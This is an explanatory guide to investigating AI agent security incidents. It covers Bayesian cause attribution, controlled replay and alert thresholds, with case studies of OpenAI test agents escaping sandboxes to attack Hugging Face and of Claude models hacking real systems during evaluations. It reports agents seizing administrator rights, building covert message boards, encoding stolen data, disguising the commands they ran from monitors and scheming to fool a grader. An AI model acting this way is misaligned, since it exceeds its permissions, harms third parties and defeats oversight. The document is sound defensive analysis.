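AISI directly observed agents taking unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. This is how often one cause occurred in testing, not the share of incidents it explains. The rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, across nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the other five models took none in 44 runs. The runs were not independent, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. AISI had also deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Eurasia Review rightly warns against reading the result as a failure rate for commercial products.

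*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts more than 200 real cases into six mechanisms, some intentional and some not. A SOC can use a public collection like this to list possible causes. To estimate how often each cause occurs, it would do better to keep its own record of closed cases, as long as it uses the same definitions throughout. Porter observes that organisations still have no shared definition of an AI incident.

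### What one piece of evidence is worth

Bayes' theorem shows how to combine such a record with the evidence in a new case:

P(cause | evidence) = P(evidence | cause) × P(cause) / P(evidence)

P(cause) is the probability of the cause before anyone looks at the evidence, P(evidence | cause) is how often that evidence appears when that cause is the true one, and P(evidence) is how often it appears overall.

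In this invented example, a SOC has closed 1,000 cases in which an assistant forwarded a file it should not have. It attributed 900 to model error, 80 to prompt injection and 20 to uninstructed action. In each case, analysts searched the complete context for text telling the assistant to forward the file. They found such text in 90% of the injections and missed it in the rest because the attacker had disguised it too well. They also found it in 0.5% of the errors and 0.5% of the uninstructed actions, because colleagues sometimes write "please forward this" for innocent reasons.

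| Cause | Past cases | Text found | No text found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | 900 | 4.5 | 895.5 |
| Prompt injection | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Uninstructed action | 20 | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| All | 1,000 | 76.6 | 923.4 |

Before the search, the probability that a new case is an injection is 80 in 1,000, or 8%. If the analyst finds the text, it rises to 72 in 76.6, or about 94%. If the analyst searches the whole context and finds nothing, it falls to 8 in 923.4, or about 1%.

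An incomplete log can still support a finding of injection, but it is a poor basis for ruling one out. Suppose the harness stored only a tenth of the context, and the text is equally likely to be in any part of the context. The analyst would then find the text in 9% of injections and in 0.05% of the other cases. Not finding it lowers the probability of injection only from 8% to about 7%. Finding it still raises the probability to about 94%, because the analyst remains 180 times as likely to find the text in an injection as in the other cases.

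The result also depends on the starting figures. If only 8 of the 1,000 past cases had been injections and the rest errors or uninstructed actions, finding the text would raise the probability to about 59%. The probability is also lower if innocent requests to forward files are common. With 80 injections but such text in 5% of the other cases, it is about 61% after a find. If earlier analysts recorded every unexplained leak as a model error without searching for injected text, the 900 is too high, and each new investigation starts by overestimating the probability of model error.

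The example considers only three causes and assumes that each case has only one. If the real cause was an employee's change to the standing instructions, the calculation would still divide the whole probability among error, injection and uninstructed action, and would probably favour error. The SOC should therefore check the history of prompts and settings first. A case with two causes, such as a faulty permission that an attacker then exploited, needs its own category or a separate estimate for each factor.

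The search for injected text also doesn't separate errors from uninstructed actions, because such text is equally rare in both. Errors outnumber uninstructed actions 45 to 1 both before and after the search. To tell them apart, the analyst needs evidence that is more common in one than in the other. Suppose the trajectory shows that a filter blocked the assistant's first attempt. Suppose also that the SOC's records contain such a block in 80% of uninstructed actions but only 1% of errors and injections. If the analyst has already searched the whole context and found no injected text, and the two kinds of evidence are independent given the cause, the block raises the probability of an uninstructed action from about 2% to about 64%.

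## How did OpenAI and Hugging Face each read the July 2026 intrusion?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face thought it was dealing with an attacker's agent. OpenAI had traced an alert to the same series of tests two weeks earlier, but it first contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies did not discover until 20 July that they were investigating the same events.

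### A hacking test with a shared server

In a technical report from August, OpenAI describes the test as a run of ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program. An agent that succeeds gets a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. OpenAI turned off the filters that block this kind of work for its customers to measure the most the models could do. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research model that was trained to be very persistent and that OpenAI did not plan to release.

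Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet. But the agents could install software from an internal server running a program called Artifactory. In May, agents in training discovered that they could leave notes for one another on this server, and on 26 May some of them reached the internet through it. Around the same time, one of OpenAI's teams noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using the notes. OpenAI does not mention any action that followed.

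### 27 June: a correct explanation

On the evening of 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights on the package server and created two accounts for themselves. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a scan that checks many machines for an open service. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

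The scan could have come from an intruder or a faulty script, but they correctly identified the agents as the source. They then treated that explanation as a reason not to contain the agents. Knowing the source didn't tell them whether the agents were staying within the limits of the test, and their own findings suggested the agents weren't, since the server was there to supply software.

OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons, but one was likely a habit from ordinary security testing, where "it's our own test" is often enough to close an alert. A SOC that traces a scan to testers the company hired can phone them and check what they agreed to do, but nobody could vouch for these agents in the same way.

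Checking the server's list of administrators might have changed the decision. The responders had already connected that server to the alert, and the two new accounts had existed on it since 20:28 and 20:37 UTC the evening before. The evidence was therefore available on 27 June, and it was worth checking even without hindsight. The staff had reason to stop the run because it had gone beyond its limits, even though nobody could reasonably have predicted an attack on Hugging Face two weeks later.

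The agents first ran their own code on the server on 29 June, through an added plugin. Stopping them on 27 June would probably have prevented that and the outage that followed. But OpenAI might then have patched the server and restarted the tests, as it did in July, and the later intrusion could still have happened.

### 5 July: a compromised server

The agents' activity overloaded the package server, which went down late on 4 July. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised account, unauthorised storage areas and plugins that could run commands. They recognised an administrator-level compromise, took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 01:16 UTC on 6 July they had a rebuilt server online. It no longer had the login that all the agents had shared, and it blocked the vulnerable paths. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's developer,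 JFrog, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

The responders did much more this time, but in their repair they mainly treated the problem as a server fault. The flaw needed fixing, but the agents had also spent weeks looking for ways around their restrictions, and a patch could not remove that tendency. OpenAI states that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board at that point, or see how significant the agents' communication was. The responders of 27 June had already found the board, but this evidence, which might have delayed the restart, had not reached the people in charge.

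OpenAI could also have learned why the agents sought administrator rights by reading their written reasoning, known as their chain of thought. At the time, OpenAI focused its monitoring of such text on internal coding work and monitored research runs less closely.

Another ambiguous sign came on 6 July, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. This suggested that the patch was working, but it also meant that something in the research environment was still trying to get out. OpenAI lists these attempts in a table it compiled afterwards, so the responders may not have seen them before the restart.

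At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. That afternoon they started a new message board, this time writing their messages as folder names. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's timeline contains no alert from those days.

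### Hugging Face: an agent without a known operator

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort security signals. The correlation between several signals exposed the intrusion, but it seems to have come late. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several tools produced signals during the attack, but their severity stayed too low and they were not connected while the attack was under way. The agents did most of their work over a weekend, and about 94% of the actions that investigators later recovered took place before Monday 13 July, the day Hugging Face cut off access.

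The team recognized that it was facing an autonomous agent because thousands of actions came from many short-lived sandboxes. It guessed that the agent ran on a harness built for security research, which was close to the truth. It did not know which model the agent used, but suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). In both cases the team assumed that an attacker had chosen the target, and it did not list the possibility that a test had escaped from an AI company.

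This gap did little harm to the response. Hugging Face could not identify the intruder but still contained it. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed law enforcement, all of which made sense whoever was operating the agent. OpenAI, by contrast, had identified its agents on 27 June and let them continue.

The investigation slowed at first because the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. When Hugging Face sent the attack records to these models over the internet, the safeguards blocked the requests. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

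Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July. Its summary, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters. Many of the details came from logs the agents had left in another organisation's code-testing sandbox, from which they had launched the attack. Hugging Face was lucky to retrieve some of these logs while stopping the intrusion, and it matched them with its own platform's logs. The agents had encoded their traffic, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. The investigators found the rest after working out the encoding key.

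### 17 to 20 July: from customer to source

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim on 16 or 17 July, asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives the earlier date, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

That would have been the obvious question for most customers, since very few customers of a hacked company are the source of the attack. But OpenAI had reason to check whether it was the source. It had just launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, similar agents had taken over one of its servers less than two weeks before, and Hugging Face had publicly described an autonomous agent on a security-research harness. These facts didn't prove a connection, but they justified searching the package server's records for traffic to Hugging Face. The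 search would probably have found some, because agents had been trying to fetch Hugging Face files through that server since 8 July. But the people who wrote to Hugging Face may not have known about the earlier compromise.

On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls, the requests by which programs obtain or use access rights. Agents running on another unreleased model had found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators again. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, as their colleagues had on 27 June, but this time they began stopping the runs, at 17:37. In the five and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials and took control of one of the underlying machines. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created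 and disabled 311 storage areas that served as message boards.

Nothing in that alert pointed to Hugging Face. During the clean-up, responders found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. On 20 July they asked the company to replace the credentials, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own incident.

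The match was suggestive but left some doubt, because hacked companies often replace more credentials than the intruder took, and Hugging Face had begun doing this as a precaution. Two further matches made the case much stronger. In its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI does not state when Hugging Face found the server's name. On its own, the name could also have meant that OpenAI was another victim and the attacker was using its server as a relay, but OpenAI had the records that ruled this out.

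OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI discovered the breach a week after it happened. People interpreted the same actions differently once they knew OpenAI was the operator. Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under US computer-crime law, and argued that an identical attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

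### Where the two timelines differ

The reports agree on the main sequence but differ on some times. The Hugging Face times below come from noze and from Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. All are in UTC.

| Event | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the July activity | 8 July, 00:06, when agents reached the internet | 9 July, 02:28, the first recovered action |
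| First commands on the outside sandbox | 9 July, 08:30 | 9 July, 04:01 |
| Administrator access to Hugging Face's clusters | Around midnight at the end of 11 July | 11 July, 22:43 |
| End of the activity | 19 July, on OpenAI's own systems | 13 July, 14:14 |

Most of these differences come from what each company could observe. Hugging Face could not see what the agents did before they reached the outside sandbox, or what they did inside OpenAI afterwards. The four-and-a-half-hour gap in the second row is harder to explain. Hugging Face worked from logs recovered from the sandbox itself, so its earlier time is probably more accurate.

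Hugging Face also revised its own account. Dubach notes that the company first gave the wrong duration and later said that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, with activity inside its systems for about two and a half. The agents had opened five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the test, but the company no longer described them as answer keys.

OpenAI's records could show which commands its agents had sent, but only Hugging Face could check what had changed on its own systems. Its review found no unauthorised software release and no bulk copying of its database. Dubach warns against reading too much into these findings, because the agents did obtain permission to change source code, and the absence of bulk copying in the reviewed logs does not prove that no data left. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials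 and keys, but the agents still opened one secret object containing 136 keys.

SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes a third set of records, 544 files that a threat-intelligence team catalogued from two public repositories where the agents had left tools, command output and stolen data. The files span eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July, when the agents were expanding their access. This is a small part of the campaign, but it gives outsiders something to compare with the companies' reports.

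No comparable check exists for OpenAI's decisions. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI brought in, helped validate OpenAI's key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI investigated and responded. The account of what the on-call staff knew on 27 June and what OpenAI's leaders knew on 5 July therefore comes from OpenAI.

### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test, and OpenAI gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues reach a different conclusion after analysing about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had learned how to generate the flag for any task, so they had little use for an answer key. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. They attacked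 Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked so they could deceive it. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI never built such a check, and the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags.

Hugging Face could hardly have discovered this from its logs, because an agent looking for answers and an agent studying the scorer would both open datasets connected with the test. The agents' purpose matters for the repair, since hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that could already generate them. OpenAI identified the tasks themselves as another likely contributor. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

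Wijk and colleagues' explanation is the better supported of the two, but it has weak points. They had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated also contained small deceptions, in which an agent made one command appear while running another. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These claims can both be true if the logs accurately recorded the command the agent made appear, even though that command never ran.

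Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. A misconfigured prompt was one of the causes of AISI's similar incident, so outsiders cannot rule out that the prompt's wording contributed here too.

### Whether an earlier alert would have helped

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI revised the monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so the claim is weaker evidence that the system would catch an unfamiliar problem.

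Someone would also have had to act on an earlier alert for it to help. On 27 June the alert worked and the responders found its source, but the run continued. When this monitoring pages a team, OpenAI now expects the team to pause the activity that triggered the page unless it can show within 30 minutes that the page was a false positive.

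## How can investigators test which cause is the right one?

Once an agent has stopped, investigators can test possible causes with a controlled replay. They restore the recorded context from just before the harmful action, change one element, and run the model many times with and without the change. If the email assistant leaks the price file much less often when a suspect email is removed, that email contributed to the leak.

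### Changing one element at a time

For the leaked price file, the investigator first reruns the model from just before the assistant chose an attachment, with nothing changed, to see how often the leak recurs. The investigator then runs a different version of the replay for each suspected cause.

| Suspected cause | What the investigator changes |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Delete the suspect line from the email |
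| Poisoned memory | Delete the note that this supplier may see all prices |
| Insider's change | Restore the earlier standing instructions |
| New model version | Run the previous version |
| Outdated search index | Return the correct file from the search |
| Uninstructed action | Let the filter accept the schedule |

The replay must not send the file to the supplier again, so the harness disables the real tools and returns recorded or simulated results. The investigator also needs a rule for counting a run as bad, such as counting it if the price file was attached to a message leaving the company. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, prefers fixed rules like this to another model's judgement, which adds its own errors.

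Restoring the starting point can be difficult because a saved state may omit something that affects the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed script in place of a model, so any difference had to come from the environment. Five copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the position in the random number sequence that decided which tool calls failed. After the researchers added it, every copy matched the original run.

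Replays can therefore agree with each other without matching the incident, so investigators should also compare the unedited replays with the recorded trajectory. If the leak never recurs in those replays, either it was rare or the replays lack something that caused it. Comparing two versions restored from the same state is still valid, but the result may apply to a situation slightly different from the incident.

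How much an investigator can test depends on their access to the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, point out that a company renting a model can replay the parts it controls, such as prompts, documents and tool results, but can't examine the model itself. Only the provider can check whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour.

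### What the counts mean

Suppose the assistant leaks the file in 14 of 20 runs with the suspect email and in 1 of 20 runs without it. Fisher's exact test gives the probability, called the p-value, of a difference at least this large if the email had no effect. If it had none, the same 15 runs would have leaked anyway, and chance alone put 14 of them in the group with the email. There are about 40.2 billion ways to pick 15 runs out of 40, and only 790,704 of them put 14 or 15 in that group. Including the equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles that number, so the p-value is about 0.00004.

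If the counts were 3 of 20 and 1 of 20, there would be 91,390 ways to pick the four leaking runs, and 55,290 of them would be at least as uneven as three to one. The p-value is about 0.6, so the result is no evidence that the email causes leaks, but it doesn't rule that out either. The email might triple the leak rate from 5% to 15%, and 20 runs of each version are too few to tell. The same proportions in 200 runs of each version, 30 leaks against 10, would give a p-value well below 0.01.

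A single replay provides much less evidence. Even if the assistant leaks the file 70% of the time with the email, a single run with the email shows no leak 30% of the time. If the assistant also leaks the file 5% of the time without the email, an analyst who runs each version once will see a leak with the email and none without it only about two-thirds of the time. If the true rates are 15% and 5%, the analyst will see this result about 14% of the time.

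Testing many possible causes, however, raises the chance of blaming a harmless one. An investigator who tests 20 harmless emails and accepts any p-value below 0.05 should expect to wrongly blame up to one of them on average. The usual correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which makes it 0.0025 here. The p-value for the result of 14 against 1 is well below that threshold.

### Contribution and intent

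If the true rates are 70% and 5%, at least 65 of every 70 leaks with the email present would not have happened without it, and the original leak was very probably one of those. Twenty runs per condition give only rough estimates, though. The 95% confidence intervals are about 46% to 88% with the email and under 1% to 25% without it.

None of this shows that anyone planted the email. The counts would look the same if a colleague had innocently written "send them whatever is in the folder". To show that there was an attack, investigators need other evidence, such as the sender's identity, text hidden from human readers, or the same line in emails to other companies. *AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, has a similar limit. It reruns an agent from the point where outside content enters the context to test whether the next action depends on that content or on the user's request,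 but an action can depend on outside content that nobody wrote with bad intent.

Deleting a whole email also changes more than the suspicious line. The context gets shorter, and the assistant may lose a fact it needs, such as the supplier's address. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four kinds of edit that help to narrow down the cause:

- correct an earlier mistake in the history
- keep the words the same but change who appears to have written them
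- replace the text with harmless text of the same length
- insert the suspected error or text into a history that didn't contain it

The second can have a large effect. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, changing the apparent source of an identical wrong claim changed the rate at which models corrected it by 23 to 93 percentage points. The fourth is a useful cross-check for the email assistant. If the hidden line also causes leaks in last week's mailbox, its effect probably doesn't depend on something else unusual in Monday's context.

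An incident can also need two causes together. If the leak needed both the hidden line and an outdated search index, removing either one would stop it, so each would appear fully responsible when tested alone. Shah instead tests combinations and divides responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each element adds across all the combinations. On an artificial case in which two steps shared the blame equally, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to 0.89, close to the correct total of 0.91. Shah validated it only on artificial cases, so its accuracy on real incidents is unknown.

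### Finding the step to test

A long trajectory can have hundreds of steps, too many for investigators to replay from each one. Research on failure attribution tries to automate the choice of step. A program receives the record of a failed run and has to identify the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In 2025, the Who&When benchmark made this a standard test on failures of multi-agent systems. According to Shah, the best method at the time found the right step in only about 14% of cases.

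Newer models do better without any special training. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Terra was best at naming the step at fault in the short runs, which average 9 steps, and got 52% right. Claude Opus 4.8 was best on the long runs, which average 29 steps, and got 39% right. The scores on long runs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests there were only 28 test cases, so the ranking of the models means little. Naming the agent at fault was easier than naming the step, and Claude Opus 5 did it correctly in 82% of the long runs.

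*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a program to find the step from the internal activity of an open-weight model as the model reads the record. The program found the right step in 45% of the short runs and 33% of the long ones. *ReCast* appears to have used a different selection of cases from Zheng and colleagues, so these scores don't show which approach is better.

ReCast reached 91% on a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, but investigators shouldn't expect that in a real incident. The benchmark contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error. Jin and colleagues also trained ReCast on other failures from the same collection. GPT-5.6 Luna, which they didn't train this way, scored 64% on this benchmark but only 32% and 19% on the two parts of Who&When, so inserted errors seem to be easier to find than those that agents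 make on their own.

Even a weak method can narrow the search for the cause. Jin and colleagues report that on one part of another benchmark, TraceElephant, ReCast ranked the right step first in 36% of cases and in the top five in 78%. An investigator could replay from all five steps. The replay is still necessary because, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue, a program that only reads the record can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened alongside the failure.

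Replay can also locate the step that caused the incident. Shah's method redraws the agent's decision at a step many times and lets each run continue. An early, irrelevant step can seem important because every later decision changes too, so Shah looks for the last step at which a new decision still significantly changes the outcome. In Shah's example, a customer service agent reads an injected demand for a refund, decides to grant it, and issues it in a later step. The method identifies the decision as the cause, though someone reading through the run might blame the refund call. For injections, *AgentTracer* (2026) traces the instruction back to its source after an incident and reconstructs the chain of actions that followed.

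### Anthropic's replays

Anthropic used controlled replay to investigate its own incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises that were meant to be offline simulations. It disclosed three such cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. In September, after more tests, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

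The clearest test involved Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. The model might have attacked because it didn't realise the company was real, or because it thought it had permission. To test each possibility, Anthropic edited the record and counted how often the model acted against the company's site.

| Version of the record | Any action against the site | Attempts to alter data, bypass a login or scan |
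|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 69% | 21% |
| Registration record of a years-old business added | 67% | 17% |
| Notice on the site that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| Operator's note that access is prohibited | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, while evidence that the company was real made almost none. This fits the model's written reasoning, in which it had already called the site real. The results also suggest that instructions should state which systems are in scope, which none of the original ones did.

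The cause was harder to identify for Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing that everything around it was simulated. If it had acted only because of that belief, evidence against the belief should have stopped it, so Anthropic added such evidence just before the model committed to its plan. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the evidence. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, though in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative. The belief therefore affected what the model did, but stopping the model took far more evidence than making it express doubt.

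Anthropic also tested whether the model carried on partly because it had already started. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came last in the context, but 40% when three more of the model's turns followed the reminder.

The third model, an unreleased research model, shows that a single run can make a model's judgement look more reliable than it is. In the original incident, it recognised a real company's name and ended its attack. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, and it never did so when a fictional name replaced the real one. Evidence that the company was real therefore seems to have helped, but the model's restraint in the original run was partly luck.

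These replays have weaknesses that would also affect a company's own replays. Simulated tool results may differ from real ones, and the model may simply continue the misbehaviour in the restored record. Anthropic also used other models to grade the results, and it trusts the differences between versions more than the absolute rates. In separate tests in a fully simulated environment, newer Claude models took severely harmful actions only after concluding that they were in a simulation. They were correct, so it is hard to know how they would act on the real internet.

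Anthropic could not establish why Mythos 5 reasoned this way and found no single cause in the model's training. When it compared two continuations of the same half-trained model, the one with more exercises that reward stopping at a boundary showed less biased reasoning. Anthropic now thinks that leaving such exercises out of Mythos 5's training was a mistake that probably contributed. It also couldn't rule out that the model was being dishonest about its beliefs. In 19% of the actions where the model called the environment simulated, tools that translate its internal activity into text showed signs that the environment was real, but these tools can produce false output. METR is investigating separately, which matters because all these results come from the company that built the models.

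### Written reasoning as evidence

Investigators naturally read a model's written reasoning first, though Anthropic admits that in July it relied too much on what Claude wrote about its beliefs. If the email assistant wrote "the schedule is blocked, so I'll share the folder", that would strongly suggest it acted without instruction. An investigator could test this by removing the block and rerunning the same context.

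A model's reasoning can be incomplete or slanted. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. But when Anthropic showed the same tool results one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. The model could evidently recognise signs of real systems, so its reasoning during the incident was a poor guide to what the evidence showed.

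Asking the model afterwards is no more reliable. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers normally and in 27% when Anthropic told it the answer was private. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it had permission to attack the company, but when asked who had given that permission, it conceded every time that it had none. An investigator who asks only one of those questions could record whichever answer that question produced as the model's view.

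Written reasoning can also mislead reviewers. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it had only the instructions, actions and results. Reviewers should therefore judge the actions once without the reasoning. They should still keep the reasoning, because the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model hadn't written about the harm it caused. In the July intrusion at Hugging Face, the agents' reasoning revealed a motive that could not be found in the victim's logs.

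Investigators can also edit a model's reasoning to test whether it influences what the model does. When Anthropic started the research model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real, the model backed off in every run, compared with none when the statement called the target simulated. A neutral opening raised the rate of backing off from 5.5% to 14%, so inserting any text may have some effect, and a fair comparison needs a neutral version too. These edits show that such a statement can change the model's action, but not that the reasoning in the original incident was complete or sincere.

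Despite these problems, Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than replays, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That preference is reasonable when a replay's results depend on small details of the set-up. But in the Opus 4.7 case, the replay gave better evidence for choosing between two specific explanations, because it measured what the model did under each one.

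### OpenAI's two comparisons

OpenAI published two figures on the causes of the July intrusion. The first is that unsolved and possibly impossible tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

OpenAI's figure shows a real imbalance when compared with the 22%, but it is still a correlation. The comparison matters because a large share can mean nothing by itself. In a collection of attacks on agents that Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined, 85% of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services, but so did 85% of the test tasks. The agents might have used the board because their tasks were impossible, but hard tasks also keep agents working longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning used the board more. To separate these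 explanations, OpenAI could repair some of the impossible tasks, keep the working time equal, and compare how often agents look for a way out.

Anthropic ran a related experiment on its research model, whose task had become impossible when its target shut down. When Anthropic told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, it quit within four turns in every run that started from the shutdown. In runs that started later, after the model had spent a long time considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. This supports the idea that impossible tasks push agents past their limits, at least when they have no accepted way to give up, but the experiment involved a different model and task.

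OpenAI's second figure comes from an intervention. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same hacking exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt used in OpenAI's products. Because OpenAI changed the conditions itself, this is much better evidence that they affect the behaviour.

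OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so it is less clear which change mattered. OpenAI also calls the experiments preliminary, doesn't give the number of runs, and names the harness as ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another. To separate the effects, it would need to test four versions: the research set-up, the new harness alone, the new prompt alone, and both together.

The drop also doesn't show where the behaviour came from. A prompt instruction to stay within bounds can suppress a tendency that an agent learned in training, and OpenAI found that agents had earned rewards in training for getting around restrictions. Anthropic tested that kind of explanation more directly in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit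 flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs.

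## Where should the alert threshold be set?

The price file left the company unnoticed because the SOC's mail model scored the message at 0.77, just below the alert threshold of 0.80. A threshold of 0.75 would have caught the leak, but it would also have flagged every harmless message that scored between 0.75 and 0.80, and there may be hundreds of those for each real leak.

### From score to alert

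A detector gives each event a score, and software raises an alert when the score passes the threshold. Developers test a detector on events they have already labelled as hostile or harmless. The detection rate is the share of hostile events it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless events it flags. Hostile events it doesn't flag are misses. Raising the threshold never increases either rate, so a team that wants fewer false alarms from the same detector usually has to accept more misses.

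Neither rate tells an analyst how likely an alert is to be real. That is the precision, the share of flagged events that are really hostile. It also depends on the base rate, the share of all events that are hostile:

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. The top of the fraction is the share of events that produce true alerts, and the bottom adds the share that produce false ones.

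### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are hostile. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 9 of the hostile actions and about 10,000 of the harmless ones. The precision is 0.09%, or roughly one hostile action in 1,100 alerts. If each investigation takes half an hour, the company needs more than 600 analysts.

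With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the detector raises 109 alerts, 9 of them real. Its precision is 8.3%, and seven analysts can handle the work. Catching more attacks helps much less. If the first detector caught all 10 attacks but still flagged 1% of harmless actions, its precision would rise only to 0.1%.

Axelsson (2000) applied this argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The paper's example is a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, where each intrusion affects ten records. Even a detector that caught all twenty of those records would need a false positive rate of about 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do.

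The base rate also changes from day to day. *VX-One* (2026) tested a system for sorting network alerts on recorded traffic in which attacks made up 41% of connections on Friday, 0.5% on Thursday and none on Monday. Every alert on Monday was therefore false, as it would have been with any detector.

An attack by agents can raise the base rate sharply because agents act so often. The actions Hugging Face recovered from the July intrusion average roughly 3,900 a day. If 3,900 of the company's million daily actions were hostile, the detector with 1% false positives would have a precision of about 26%. A team that has confirmed an attack should therefore lower the threshold for the accounts and agents involved.

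### When an alert is worth investigating

Suppose an investigation costs c and averts a loss of L if the action turns out to be hostile. If the probability of an attack is p, the investigation averts p × L on average. It is worth doing when p × L is greater than c, which means when:

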